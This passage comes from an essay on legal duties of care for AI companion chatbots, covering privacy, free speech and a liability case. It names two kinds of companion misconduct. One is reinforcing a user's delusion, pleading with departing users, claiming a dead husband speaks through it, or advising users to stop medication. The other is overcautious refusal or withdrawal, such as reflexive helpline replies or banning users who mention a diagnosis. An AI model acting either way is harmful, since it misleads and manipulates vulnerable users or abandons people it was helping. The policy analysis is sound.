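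Privacy is a stronger objection to some versions of a duty of care than to others. A duty to find every user who is becoming ill would push companies to read everyone's conversations and keep files on their mental state. Those files can leak or pass to a new owner in a bankruptcy. A duty to build a companion that doesn't endorse delusions requires much less access to private conversations, because developers can test for this with simulated users and donated chats. It would be better for the law to require the second duty and reserve monitoring and notifying trusted contacts for users who have agreed to them.

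In a Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whatever the court decides, a duty not to reinforce Rafael's delusion would only require a company to control its own product's replies, not to predict his behavior.

In the US, free speech is the hardest legal problem. The judge in Garcia's case said she wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was speech, and the case settled with the question still open. If the output counts as speech, a law that penalizes companions for agreeing with false beliefs would require courts to decide which beliefs are false. That would be dangerous for religion and politics, and it would discourage fiction, since a story about a radio that speaks to one man looks much like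 Rafael's delusion.

Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by first regulating conduct that has little to do with the user's opinions. They could forbid a companion from pleading with someone who says goodbye, claiming that a dead husband is speaking through it, or telling a user to stop taking prescribed medication. They could also require testing without dictating what the companion says. A court might still strike down such a law, and the law wouldn't directly stop a companion from agreeing about the radio, so Rafael might still have to rely on a negligence suit for that.

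Finally, fear of lawsuits could make companions worse. A company might decide that it is safest to end every sad conversation with a helpline number or to ban users who mention a diagnosis. Maureen would then lose a companion that helped her in the first weeks, and a housebound man might lose the only one he has. The risk is serious because lawsuits come mostly from people harmed by what a chatbot said, and few people will sue because their companion stopped supporting them.

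A duty of care should also treat abrupt refusals and sudden withdrawal as foreseeable harms, and regulators should require companies to test for them. A company that meets a published testing standard could receive some protection from lawsuits over individual replies, which would give it less reason to make the companion refuse or withdraw. The protection should end if the company's monitoring shows a problem and the company ignores it.
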